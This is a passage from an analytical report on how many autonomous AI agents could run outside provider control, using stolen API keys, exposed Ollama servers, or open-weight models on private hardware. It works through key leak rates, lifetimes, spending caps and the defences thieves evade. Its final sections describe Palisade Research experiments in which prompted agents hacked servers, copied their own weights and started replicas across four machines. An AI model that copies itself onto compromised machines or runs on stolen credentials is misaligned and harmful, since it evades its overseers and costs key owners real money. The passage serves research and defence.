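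Finally, the access may stop. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they published. Some sellers never deliver what they promise. Okta describes one who charged $40 for an account with an AI video company, on the grounds that a new account would last longer than a hacked one. The seller falsely said the account would become a paid membership when the free trial ended.

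Buying from several shops protects an operator against interruptions less than it seems to, because some shops resell access they buy wholesale from a larger relay. Agents with keys from three different shops might all depend on the same pool of accounts.

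## How many agents stolen keys could support

A thief with one good API key can run some agents until somebody cancels it. Keeping a population of agents going takes a steady supply of new keys, and a short formula relates that supply to the number of agents:

N = k × T × q ÷ a

- *k* is the number of usable keys that thieves gain each day. A usable key works and belongs to an account that can pay.
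- *T* is the average time, in days, that a key keeps working after the theft.
- *q* is the number of tokens a day that a thief can get from one key.
- *a* is the number of tokens a day that one agent uses.

The product kT is the average number of stolen keys live at once. If thieves gain five keys a day and each lasts three days, about 15 are live. Multiplying kT by q gives the daily supply of tokens, and dividing that by a gives the number of agents it can support. This number is an upper limit because it assumes that agents use every stolen token, whereas much of the known demand comes from people chatting with models.

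### One key at full quota

In Sysdig's 2024 worst case, a thief uses 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, or 2.88 billion tokens a day. That would support 288 agents using 10 million tokens a day each, or about 29 using 100 million. It could instead support about 1,380 of the household agents priced earlier, or about 14 of the coding agents.

The current rate limit on Anthropic's Start tier allows enough output for 120 coding agents or 4,800 household agents, but the coding agents would reach the $500 monthly spending cap and stop within an hour.

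Thieves have got far more than this from accounts with higher limits. In the October 2026 theft that Wiz followed, about 720,000 calls succeeded in 30 hours. That was enough to support 240 coding agents, each making 2,400 requests a day. The calls in Google's million-dollar case could have supported about 625 agents. Both figures are rough, because one call can be many times longer than another.

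The lifetime of a key matters as much as its quota. Suppose thieves gain one new key a day. The middle columns use Sysdig's quota, and the last column uses a Start account at Fable 5.2 prices:

| Each key works for | Agents using 10 million tokens a day | Agents using 100 million tokens a day | Coding agents, $500 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8,640 | 864 | 4 |
| 7 days | 2,016 | 202 | 4 |
| 1 day | 288 | 29 | 4 |
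| 1 hour | 12 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

These figures are averages over time. A thief whose only key lasts an hour can run 288 of the lighter agents for that hour and none for the rest of the day. Keeping 1,000 of the heavier agents running around the clock takes 35 working keys at any given time. Thieves would need just over one new key a day if each lasted a month, and about 830 a day if each lasted an hour.

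The last column hardly changes because the thief can spend the whole $500 in 48 minutes. Cancelling the key after an hour is too late to save any of it. (A key that survives into the next calendar month gives the thief another $500.)

The supply also has to be regular. If thefts are random and independent, the chance that no key is live at a given moment is e^(−kT). That is 37% with an average of one live key, 5% with three and less than 0.01% with ten. In practice, many keys come from the same breach and may stop working at the same time, so gaps are more likely than this.

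### How many keys leak

GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked credentials, publishes the largest count. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), its report, lists 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services on public GitHub in 2025, about 3,500 a day and 81% more than in 2024.

Far fewer of the leaked keys would be useful to someone running agents, because the count includes keys for services such as web search and voice as well as language models. GitGuardian found more than 130,000 leaks of keys for Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and 113,000 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but only 6,273 for xAI.

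Many leaked keys don't work. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when tested. In data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that stole secrets from 6,943 developer machines and build servers, at least 11% of the 33,185 unique secrets still worked. Both sets include many secrets unrelated to AI. If 8.8% of leaked AI keys also worked, thieves could find around 300 working keys a day in public code.

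Infostealers are another source of stolen keys. The batch that Okta examined contained about one working AI key for every 245 infected machines, and the keys were for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. Lumma, an infostealer that Microsoft and several police forces disrupted in 2025, infected more than 394,000 Windows machines between March and May of that year, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. At Okta's rate, those machines would have yielded about 1,600 keys, or roughly 20 a day. The true number was probably lower because fewer people had such keys in 2025.

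Google accidentally created another supply of exposed keys. For years it told developers that the keys they used for services such as Google Maps were safe to put in a web page, because they only identified the project to bill. When a developer turned on Gemini in the same project, the old key could start working for Gemini too, without warning. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon describes a search of a public archive of web pages from November 2025 that found 2,863 such keys, including some of Google's own.

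That number is an estimate of kT rather than k, since it is a count of keys live at one time. If each key had given a thief $250 a month, the cap on Google's lowest paid tier today, together they would have paid for about 190 coding agents or 5,900 household agents at Fable 5.2 prices. Google started blocking the keys from Gemini after Leon's company, Truffle Security, reported them.

### How long a stolen key lasts

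Thieves now use a stolen key for almost all of the time it remains valid. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes decoy servers that hand out fake Amazon credentials and raise an alarm when anyone uses them. Over six days, visitors on rented Google Cloud machines took about 50 sets of these credentials. They disguised their scans as visits from AI companies' web crawlers and looked for the files where Claude, Cursor and other coding tools keep their keys.

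On 29 August one of these machines took 17 sets of credentials and began trying them on Amazon Bedrock within ten seconds. It sent 19 requests to Amazon's cheapest text model, and they all failed because the credentials were fake and had no permissions. If a real key had leaked at nine in the morning and its owner replaced keys every night, the thief would have had most of a day to use it.

In other experiments, thieves took a little longer to use the keys, partly because they had to find them first. Cabra reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that the security company Entro posted working Amazon keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Thieves first tried a key after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case. One thief began by looking up how much the account usually spent, which is a good way to estimate q.

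There is much less evidence about when keys stop working. Permiso planted a key in 2024, and Amazon blocked it about 35 hours after one thief's calls rose into the thousands. By then other thieves had been trying it for nearly six weeks. The key in the Wiz case lasted through four days of very light use and then 30 hours of heavy use. Two cases aren't many, but they suggest that a heavily used key lasts a day or two and a lightly used one much longer.

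A key that nobody uses may last for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked when they leaked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Nearly 70% had worked a year earlier, so fewer than one in ten of those stopped working during the year. The sample covers all kinds of secrets, and AI keys may not last as long, judging by Fishbein's test of keys from old program files.

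The average lifetime is misleading when lifetimes vary this much. If owners cancel 90% of stolen keys within an hour and overlook the other 10% for 30 days, the average lifetime is about three days, but the overlooked keys make up 99% of those live at any moment. Finding the overlooked keys would therefore nearly end the supply, while cancelling the rest faster would hardly affect the number of agents.

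### What a capped key is worth

With a spending cap, a key is worth a fixed sum to the thief. If a thief can spend that sum before anyone cancels the key, its lifetime no longer matters, and the formula becomes:

N = k × B ÷ c

Here B is the money left under the cap and c is the cost of running one agent for a day. The table shows how many agents one new key a day could support, using Fable 5.2 prices for every provider and ignoring the owner's own use:

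| Monthly cap | Coding agents | Household agents |
|---|---|---|
| $250 (Google Tier 1) | 2 | 62 |
| $500 (Anthropic Start) | 4 | 123 |
| $2,000 (Google Tier 2) | 16 | 493 |
| $20,000 (lowest cap in Google Tier 3) | 159 | about 4,900 |
| $200,000 (Anthropic Scale) | about 1,590 | about 49,000 |

The larger figures would require the thief to spend the whole cap before losing the key, which rate limits might prevent. Even so, one key from a large customer can be worth hundreds from new accounts. New accounts have also become more valuable. Anthropic's lowest cap was $100 a month in May 2026, according to Respan, so a thief who spends a new account's whole cap today may get five times as much as then.

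If thieves found 300 working keys a day and got an average of $500 from each, they would take roughly $150,000 a day, enough to run about 1,200 coding agents or 37,000 household agents. Many accounts would yield less than $500, and a few would yield far more. Unit 42's estimate for the malicious traffic it traced is of the same order, at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Because the $500 is a guess, this match is only weak support for the total.

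A small model would allow many more agents. On GPT-6 Luna, $500 would run about 7,800 household agents for a day. Thirty-two keys a day, each good for $500 of usage, could keep 250,000 of these simple agents running, about as many as Mirai had infected devices in September 2016. The operator would need OpenAI keys with high enough rate limits and a way to spread the work evenly among them.

### Defences and the terms they change

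| Defence | What it reduces | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning code before publication | k | Keys in a format the scanner doesn't know; keys taken from private machines |
| Scanning after publication | T | Owners who ignore the warning |
| Short-lived credentials | T | Thieves who can keep renewing them |
| Network restrictions | k | Agents on the owner's own machines |
| Spending caps | q, or the total value B | Use before the cap takes effect; accounts with high caps |
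| Anomaly alerts | T | Light use; unexpected methods |

GitHub's Push Protection blocks some secrets before a developer can publish them, but it takes time to cover new providers, and GitGuardian gives the 113,000 DeepSeek keys as an example. When a secret gets through, GitGuardian emails the person who published it, and it sent 2.5 million such emails in 2025. A large share of the secrets from 2022 still work, which suggests that many owners do nothing. Replacing a key can be awkward, because the owner has to find every program that uses it.

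A provider can act without waiting for a key's owner. Leon reports that Google plans to block leaked keys from accessing Gemini by default, and to limit new keys from its AI Studio to Gemini alone. The second change wouldn't by itself stop a Maps key from gaining access to Gemini.

Short-lived credentials cap T. If a credential expires after an hour, a thief who tests it in ten seconds can still use it for nearly the whole hour, but then needs a new credential. Okta recommends a login system that gives programs short-lived tokens and keeps the longer-lived renewal token in protected storage. Infostealers can sometimes take the renewal token too, which gives the thief access for as long as that token lasts.

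Network restrictions limit a key to approved internet addresses. A thief on another network can't use the key, so it doesn't count toward k. But malware that runs its agent on the owner's machine would send requests from an approved address.

Anomaly alerts depend on knowing how thieves behave. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alarm when someone uses the same long-term key to list the available models and then call one within 15 minutes. Some of the thieves in Permiso's experiment listed models in this way. The rule would probably have missed the thief on hrbrmstr's servers, who called a model without listing any, and one of Entro's, who used a different command to check what was available.

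Permiso found that OAI Reverse Proxy, a relay program used by thieves, rejects an Amazon key by default if the account records its prompts. Turning on recording might therefore remove a key from k for anyone using the program's default settings. But thieves still heavily used the key Permiso planted, even though its account recorded everything.

### Which caps are on by default

The main providers now limit monthly spending automatically, but often at a level far above what a small customer spends.

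| Provider | Automatic monthly limit | Limit the customer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 on the standard tiers | A lower limit, including one for each workspace |
| OpenAI | Depends on the account's tier | A hard limit for the organisation or a project |
| Google (Gemini API) | $250, $2,000, or $20,000 to $100,000 and above | A cap for each project |

Anthropic says its limits are partly meant to reduce accidental overspending. But its largest customers have no standard cap, and Google's caps don't cover customers who pay by invoice, so some of the most valuable keys at both companies fall outside the automatic limits.

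OpenAI's optional limit is easy to misunderstand because, according to the company's *Spend limits*, setting an amount doesn't stop requests unless the customer also switches on enforcement. Without enforcement, the customer only gets an alert and requests continue. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that limits that used to stop requests had started only sending notifications. That customer's team planned to write its own program to restrict projects that overspent. OpenAI now offers enforced limits again.

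Caps also depend on billing data, which arrives late. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed a hard limit. Google's *Billing* puts the delay for Gemini at up to about ten minutes and adds that long agent sessions may exceed a project's cap. Google's spending graphs can take 24 hours to update, so an owner watching them could miss most of a theft. PPC Land mentions a developer who deleted every key and then saw charges rise by $200 in 20 minutes, which late billing data could explain.

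Ten minutes of stolen usage costs little in most thefts, but it is expensive in the largest ones. At the average rate of spending in Google's million-dollar case, ten minutes would cost about $20,000.

Google Cloud, which also sells access to models through its Agent Platform, added spending caps more recently. *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a July preview that lets customers set a monthly ceiling for one service in one project. Google emails the customer at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, then blocks further use until someone lifts the block by hand. For AI services, the block should take effect within minutes. In the same release, Google added warnings about unusual spending that arrive before the final billing data is ready. A thief who turns on a service the customer has never used would avoid the cap unless the customer had set one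 for that service too.

Prepaid credit can also cap spending. New Gemini customers get a prepaid plan by default, and all their keys stop working when the balance reaches zero. But Google recommends automatic top-ups to avoid interruptions, and these let a thief keep spending unless the customer also sets a monthly limit on them.

### The $82,000 Gemini bill

On 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used a Google Cloud key stolen from three developers in Mexico to run up $82,314.44 in charges, mostly on Gemini 3 Pro's text and image models, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The developers' usual bill was about $180 a month. At Fable 5.2 prices, the stolen usage would have paid for about 330 coding agents or 10,000 household agents for those two days.

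The developers deleted the exposed keys, turned off Gemini and asked Google for help. Google replied that customers are responsible for protecting their own credentials. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the developers feared paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt them. One of them argued that Google should have stopped the charges or asked for confirmation, since such a jump was "obvious abuse".

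If the charges grew at an even pace, they rose by about $29 a minute, and a $500 project cap with a ten-minute delay would have held the bill to about $800. Google's automatic cap might have helped much less, because it rises with the total a customer has paid, even if the customer's needs stay the same. A customer reaches Tier 3 after paying $1,000 in total, which a team paying $180 a month would do in less than six months. The lowest cap in that tier is $20,000, or 111 times the team's normal monthly bill.

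There are reasonable arguments for making a key's owner pay for a thief's use. The owner decides where to keep the key and who can see it. A sudden rise in use might come from a successful product launch, and a provider that cut off every customer whose use jumped would do a lot of damage. If providers refunded every theft, dishonest customers could sell access to their own keys and report them stolen.

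But the provider sees the rise first, can stop it fastest, and chooses the default settings. Google's own advice had led developers to publish their Google Maps keys. Google first responded to Truffle Security's report by saying the keys were working as intended, then accepted a week later that it was a bug. It is unclear how the Mexican team's key leaked, and the developers deny knowingly exposing it.

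If the owner always pays, the provider has less reason to reduce T, even though it can act within minutes and a small owner may not look at the bill for weeks. The provider still loses something, because a bankrupt customer may never pay and stolen use takes up processors that other customers want. Okta notes that some AI providers limit the damage by logging users out and removing their payment cards when they detect abuse.

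Google announced its project caps on 16 March 2026, less than five weeks after the theft. It was probably already working on them when the theft happened, so the bill may have had little to do with the decision. Stephen and Babar (2026) write in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that customers are responsible for anything they spend beyond the cap during the ten-minute delay, so the owner of a stolen key would still bear that loss.

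Google can also make exceptions. A commenter on Maruccia's article reported accidentally running up about $1,000 in Gemini charges and getting a refund within about a day. Owners have little to rely on if refunds depend on the size of the bill or the support team's discretion. Okta lists other recent losses of $25,000 for one software architect and $600,000 in credits for an AI testing organisation.

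### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Providers can also pursue the people who sell stolen access. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, part of a group it calls Storm-2139, in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into accounts with AI services (including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service), and resold the access. Some members wrote the tools for this, and others adapted and sold them. Buyers used the service to make sexual images, many of celebrities who had not consented.

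The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members tried to guess who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members wrote to the lawyers blaming one another. One sender claimed that a relay in the network had more than 3,500 users. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer cases to the police in the United States and abroad.

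In a later summary, Microsoft says the seizure cut off the group's income and limited its ability to misuse AI, but gives no figures. On the same page, it reports that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after its action against Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. It also mentions arrests or prison sentences in two other cases, but none for Storm-2139.

Closing one seller's website doesn't cancel the stolen keys. Another relay can use them until their owners or the provider revoke them. The software is also easy to replace. Microsoft's amended complaint describes one defendant's version of OAI Reverse Proxy on GitHub, which worked with Google's cloud and what appeared to be stolen Google keys. A group that loses access to one provider may therefore be able to move to another.

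The lawsuit probably had more effect on the people involved. Selling stolen access is less attractive when a large company can find out the seller's name, and the members' reactions suggest that they worried about being identified. The lawsuit didn't stop the wider trade, and much larger thefts followed in 2026.

### Heavy use and competition for keys

The formula treats T and q as independent, but heavy use tends to expose a key. In the Wiz case, the thief made at most 120 calls a day during the quiet period, fewer than the 200 a day that one household agent makes. The 800,000 calls that followed would have taken about 18 years at 120 a day. Heavy use therefore gave the thief far more calls than staying quiet would have, even though the thief lost the key.

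A patient thief might instead take too little for the key's owner to notice. If an owner wouldn't notice a 10% increase in the bill, a thief could take $18 a month from a team that pays $180, enough to run the household agent on Fable 5.2 for four days. From a company that pays $100,000 a month, the thief could take $10,000, enough to run 82 household agents all month and to keep them running for as long as the key worked.

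Several thieves can find the same key. Attempts to use the key Permiso planted came from 12 networks. Thieves who share a key share its quota, so adding up what each could do with it would count the same tokens several times. A thief who uses a shared key lightly may still lose it when someone else uses it heavily, so each has a reason to use it heavily before the others do. Keys in public code, where anyone can find them, are therefore likely to stop working quickly. A key that only one thief has could support a few agents for much longer.

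## Running agents on open-weight models without a provider

An operator who runs a downloaded open-weight model has no API key that a provider could cancel. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that developers who publish a model's weights permanently give up controls such as the ability to monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model.

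Other people can still stop agents that run on hardware the operator doesn't own. A cloud company can close the account used to rent the processors, and the owner of a hacked machine can switch it off. On the operator's own hardware, the agents can run until something breaks or the power goes off, but the operator has to supply the memory, processing speed and electricity that a provider would have supplied.

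### Which computers can hold a model

A model's parameters are its weights, and the processor needs enough memory for all of them plus some room to work:

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers usually publish models at one or two bytes per parameter. Users can compress them to four bits (half a byte) per parameter, with some loss of quality. The working memory is mostly the cache for each conversation, which was 2 to 5 gigabytes for a mid-sized model in the earlier examples.

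Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B needs 13.5 gigabytes of memory for its weights and perhaps 5 more for a long conversation. That fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes. Without compression, the model needs a data-centre GPU such as the A100.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is at the other extreme. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model when Moonshot announced it in July, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, far more memory than any ordinary home computer has. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and needs a large server.

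| Model | Weights at 2 bytes | At 1 byte | At half a byte | What could run it at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | A laptop with an 8 GB graphics card |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | A gaming computer with a 24 GB or 32 GB card |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB | A desktop with 96 GB of memory |
| Amazon Ergo | 2,200 GB | 1,100 GB | 550 GB | A server with eight 80 GB GPUs |
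| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Eighteen 80 GB GPUs in several servers |

These figures are slightly low, because common four-bit formats keep some of the weights at higher precision.

The desktop in the third row works because the model uses only 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token, as the "A10B" in its name indicates. At half a byte per parameter, the processor reads about 5 gigabytes per token. An ordinary desktop that reads 50 gigabytes a second from memory could therefore write at most 10 tokens a second. A 500-token reply would take at least 50 seconds, which would be painfully slow for a coding agent. But the household agent priced earlier writes only 30,000 tokens a day, which would take at least 50 minutes, plus the time to process its input.

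### Speed and electricity at home

A gaming card such as the RTX 5090 is much faster, with memory rated at about 1,800 gigabytes a second. With Qwen3.6-27B and a 5-gigabyte cache, it could generate at most 97 tokens a second. At that speed, the coding agent's 1.2 million output tokens a day would take about three and a half hours. It would take longer in practice, because real speeds are lower and the card would also have to process new input.

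If the whole computer draws 700 watts under full load and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it at full load all day costs $2.86. Epoch AI put the price of the card at under $2,500 in August 2025, or $2.28 a day over three years. The card can handle three long conversations at once, so each coding agent costs about $1.71 per day, excluding the purchase price of the rest of the computer, compared with $3.06 for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest hosted model in the earlier comparison. The saving is small if the computer is idle most of the day, and disappears if the home model needs many more attempts to finish a job.

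Electricity use could reveal an agent running on someone else's computer. At full load, the owner would hear the fans and pay about $86 more a month for power. The household agent would be much harder to notice, because the graphics card could generate its daily output in little more than five minutes.

For the largest models, electricity is a practical obstacle as well as an expense. Eighteen H100s draw up to 700 watts each, or 12.6 kilowatts together, and would use about 300 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly ten times as much as an average American home. That electricity would cost about $51 a day, compared with $1,080 to $1,728 to rent the GPUs at the rates used earlier.

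### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding the first public closed model to reach each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined measure of ability. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

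Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. On that estimate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can. Mozilla considers either kind of model good enough for tasks under eight hours, so the gap would matter mainly to operators who want agents to complete longer tasks alone.

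The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in some fields. AISI tested two open-weight models on hacking tasks and found them four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

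In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. The gap may have widened again after closed models improved sharply in April 2026, but Barry used a different measure from AISI, so the two results don't establish a trend. Open-weight models also trailed by about seven months on a furniture-assembly reasoning test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

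These comparisons mostly involve models too large for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. If the same range still holds, a gaming computer can now run a model close to the best of December 2025 to June 2026.

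Better small models could let more agents run on home hardware. Osman, speaking at a 2026 conference, predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on a 32-gigabyte card within about 18 months (AI Engineer (2026)). Osman expected local models to stay behind frontier models. But a fixed job such as sorting email doesn't get harder as frontier models improve, so once a home model can do it, the operator no longer needs a provider for that job.

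### The 175,000 exposed servers

Some operators use other people's hardware without breaking in. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. It doesn't require a password, but by default it accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. An owner can change one setting to use it from elsewhere, but doing so may open it to the whole internet.

SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, looked for these servers for 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. According to The Hacker News (2026), a little over 30% were in China, and the United States was also among the leading countries.

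The 175,108 figure is a running total, and far fewer servers were online at once. About 63,000 of them (36%) appeared in the scans only once, while a core of about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for roughly 76% of the observations. The scans averaged about 24,700 observations a day. If they recorded each reachable server once a day, about that many servers, or one seventh of the total, were online on a typical day. The total may also count some computers more than once, because home internet addresses can change.

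Most of these machines probably had modest hardware, judging by the models on them. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers, closely followed by smaller sizes. Of the formats the scans recorded, 72% were four-bit. A model with 8 to 14 billion parameters takes up roughly 4 to 7 gigabytes in a four-bit format, which many gaming cards can hold. The three most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2.

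Between 32% and 56% of the servers were on home or other telecom connections, depending on how SentinelLABS classified the networks. These servers tended to have more models stored but were less often running one when scanned. Servers at smaller cloud companies stayed online more steadily.

More than 48% of servers advertised tool calling, which means that a model can produce the structured requests an agent needs. An outsider looking for free inference can supply a separate harness to carry out those requests, so the server doesn't need to be connected to other software. SentinelLABS treats the label as a sign that many servers did have such connections and could take actions. That may be true of some, but the label alone doesn't show it.

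SentinelLABS also identified 5,000 servers that combined high capability with good availability. They were online 87% of the time on average, so about 4,350 were available at any moment. If each could serve one conversation at a time, they could support about 4,350 constantly busy agents, or about 43,500 household agents if no more than one in ten were active at once. The larger figure is about a sixth of the number of devices Mirai had infected in September 2016. Both estimates assume that the owners aren't using their own models and that other strangers haven't found the same servers.

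An agent using one of these servers would be without its model 13% of the time. If its harness could switch between two servers, as OpenClaw does between paid providers, the agent would be without a model less than 2% of the time, assuming the servers' outages were independent.

No single company can shut down all these servers. A cloud company can contact a customer or disconnect a rented machine, but many of these servers run on home connections. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network type of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. Each owner can end the free access by adding a password, blocking outside connections or turning off the computer.

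### An exposed server in place of a paid API

On 12 June 2026, Sysdig saw someone use an exposed Ollama server to run an automated attack tool that was still under development. The tool requested at least seven models by name (Clark 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*). Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an Ollama server doesn't provide. The other four were open-weight models with about 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Clark concluded that the developer had built the tool to work with several providers and had pointed it at the free server instead of a paid API.

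The first session lasted about eight and a half hours. Three more sessions, starting two days later, totalled about six and a half hours. The tool's developer added and revised features between requests. The targets were all on private practice networks, and Sysdig saw no attack on a public machine. The developer's purpose is unclear, and the tool might have been for legitimate security work, but Clark points out that taking the computing power was still illegal.

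The tool makes hundreds of model calls per attack, and Clark argues that an exposed server is attractive because it has no quota and is free to use. But using one probably saved little money. Renting an A100 for the same 15 hours would have cost $15 to $30. A thousand calls with 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each would cost about 75 cents on GPT-6 Luna, or $60 on Claude Fable 5.2 without caching.

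A developer testing one tool may have cared more about avoiding a provider's checks and payment records than about saving money. The savings would matter more to someone running thousands of agents, but they would also need thousands of servers or a few very powerful ones.

Free inference also meant a loss of privacy. Sysdig could see requests to the server and captured the tool's complete design, because the tool sent its full instructions each time. An operator can't assume an exposed server belongs to a careless owner, since some are decoys like the Pillar Security ones described earlier. But owners who exposed their servers by accident are unlikely to read the requests. Clark expects them to notice at most a busy processor and an open connection.

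### Palisade's self-copying agents

An agent running on an open-weight model can also copy that model to another computer. In May 2026, the AI safety group Palisade Research reported an experiment in which agents broke into a computer, copied their model and harness onto it, and started the copy. The researchers (Air and colleagues) counted an attempt as successful only if the copied model answered requests on the new machine.

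Most runs used two isolated environments on a GPU server, one for the agent and one for a website with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers gave the agent one prompt that named the target and told it to break in, find the login details and set up a copy. It had to identify the flaw and choose a way in without human help. When the agent used an open-weight model, it started a second agent to do the copying, so that the first agent's long record of the break-in wouldn't fill the model's context window.

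The researchers also tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These agents couldn't copy their own weights, which remained on the companies' computers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Across the whole project the researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the prompt. The main results for the first target were:

| Model controlling the agent | Hardware for the model | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
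|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Across all runs, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 27% of the time and Qwen3.5-122B 7%. Refusals are a weak barrier for open-weight models because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to refuse less often.

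Qwen3.6-27B did better than the larger Qwen3.5-122B, but the evidence for a real difference is limited. There were few runs, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 22% to 47% for the smaller model and 10% to 33% for the larger one. The two models also used different harnesses. The result still shows that an agent can sometimes complete the whole process with a model that runs on one A100.

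Many of the failures happened during copying. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs, but the second agent started in only half of those. All nine runs that transferred the weights produced a working copy. Qwen3.6-27B transferred the weights in 27 runs and got the model working in 16. Air and colleagues attribute the failures after the second agent started mostly to slow transfers and conversations that grew too long for the model, which a better harness might fix. They cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target.

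Closed models also improved quickly on Palisade's test. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs without a refusal. Opus 4.5 reached 16% that November, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% in February 2026. In AISI's later tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and Opus 4.5 on long ones. If those comparisons carry over to Palisade's test, GLM-5.2 might succeed between 16% and 81% of the time, though it could need much more memory than the Qwen models.

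### The chain across four machines

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India from three companies. Each machine had a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with a single prompt, and set up the network so that the same name referred to the next target on every machine.

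The agent broke into the American machine and installed a copy of its model and harness. It also passed on the prompt, so the copy attacked the Finnish machine, and the next copy attacked the Indian one. Each website had a different flaw. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and no human was involved after the start. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

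This was one completed chain, so it doesn't give a success rate. If each step independently worked a third of the time, a single attempt at all three would succeed about 4% of the time. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, 9% of attempts from the first copy and 6% from the second succeeded, again excluding refusals.

The targets were much easier to break into than most real servers. Each had a single, simple flaw and no security software, and each held login details in a place where a real website would rarely keep them. The researchers also gave the agents a specific machine to attack, with enough storage and a suitable GPU, so the agents never had to search the internet for one.

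### Whether there are enough machines

Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs is probably the main bottleneck for this kind of spread. They expect the pool of such servers to grow as capable models shrink and more people install GPUs. For now, the bottleneck seems more important than this expected growth because it affects every step of the chain.

If targets were unlimited and every copy made one more copy each hour, a single agent would become 250,000 in about 18 hours, or in about 43 hours if only one attempt in three succeeded. But with Qwen3.6-27B at full size, every new agent would need its own GPU of about the A100's class, and there are probably far fewer than 250,000 reachable, vulnerable and unused machines of that kind.

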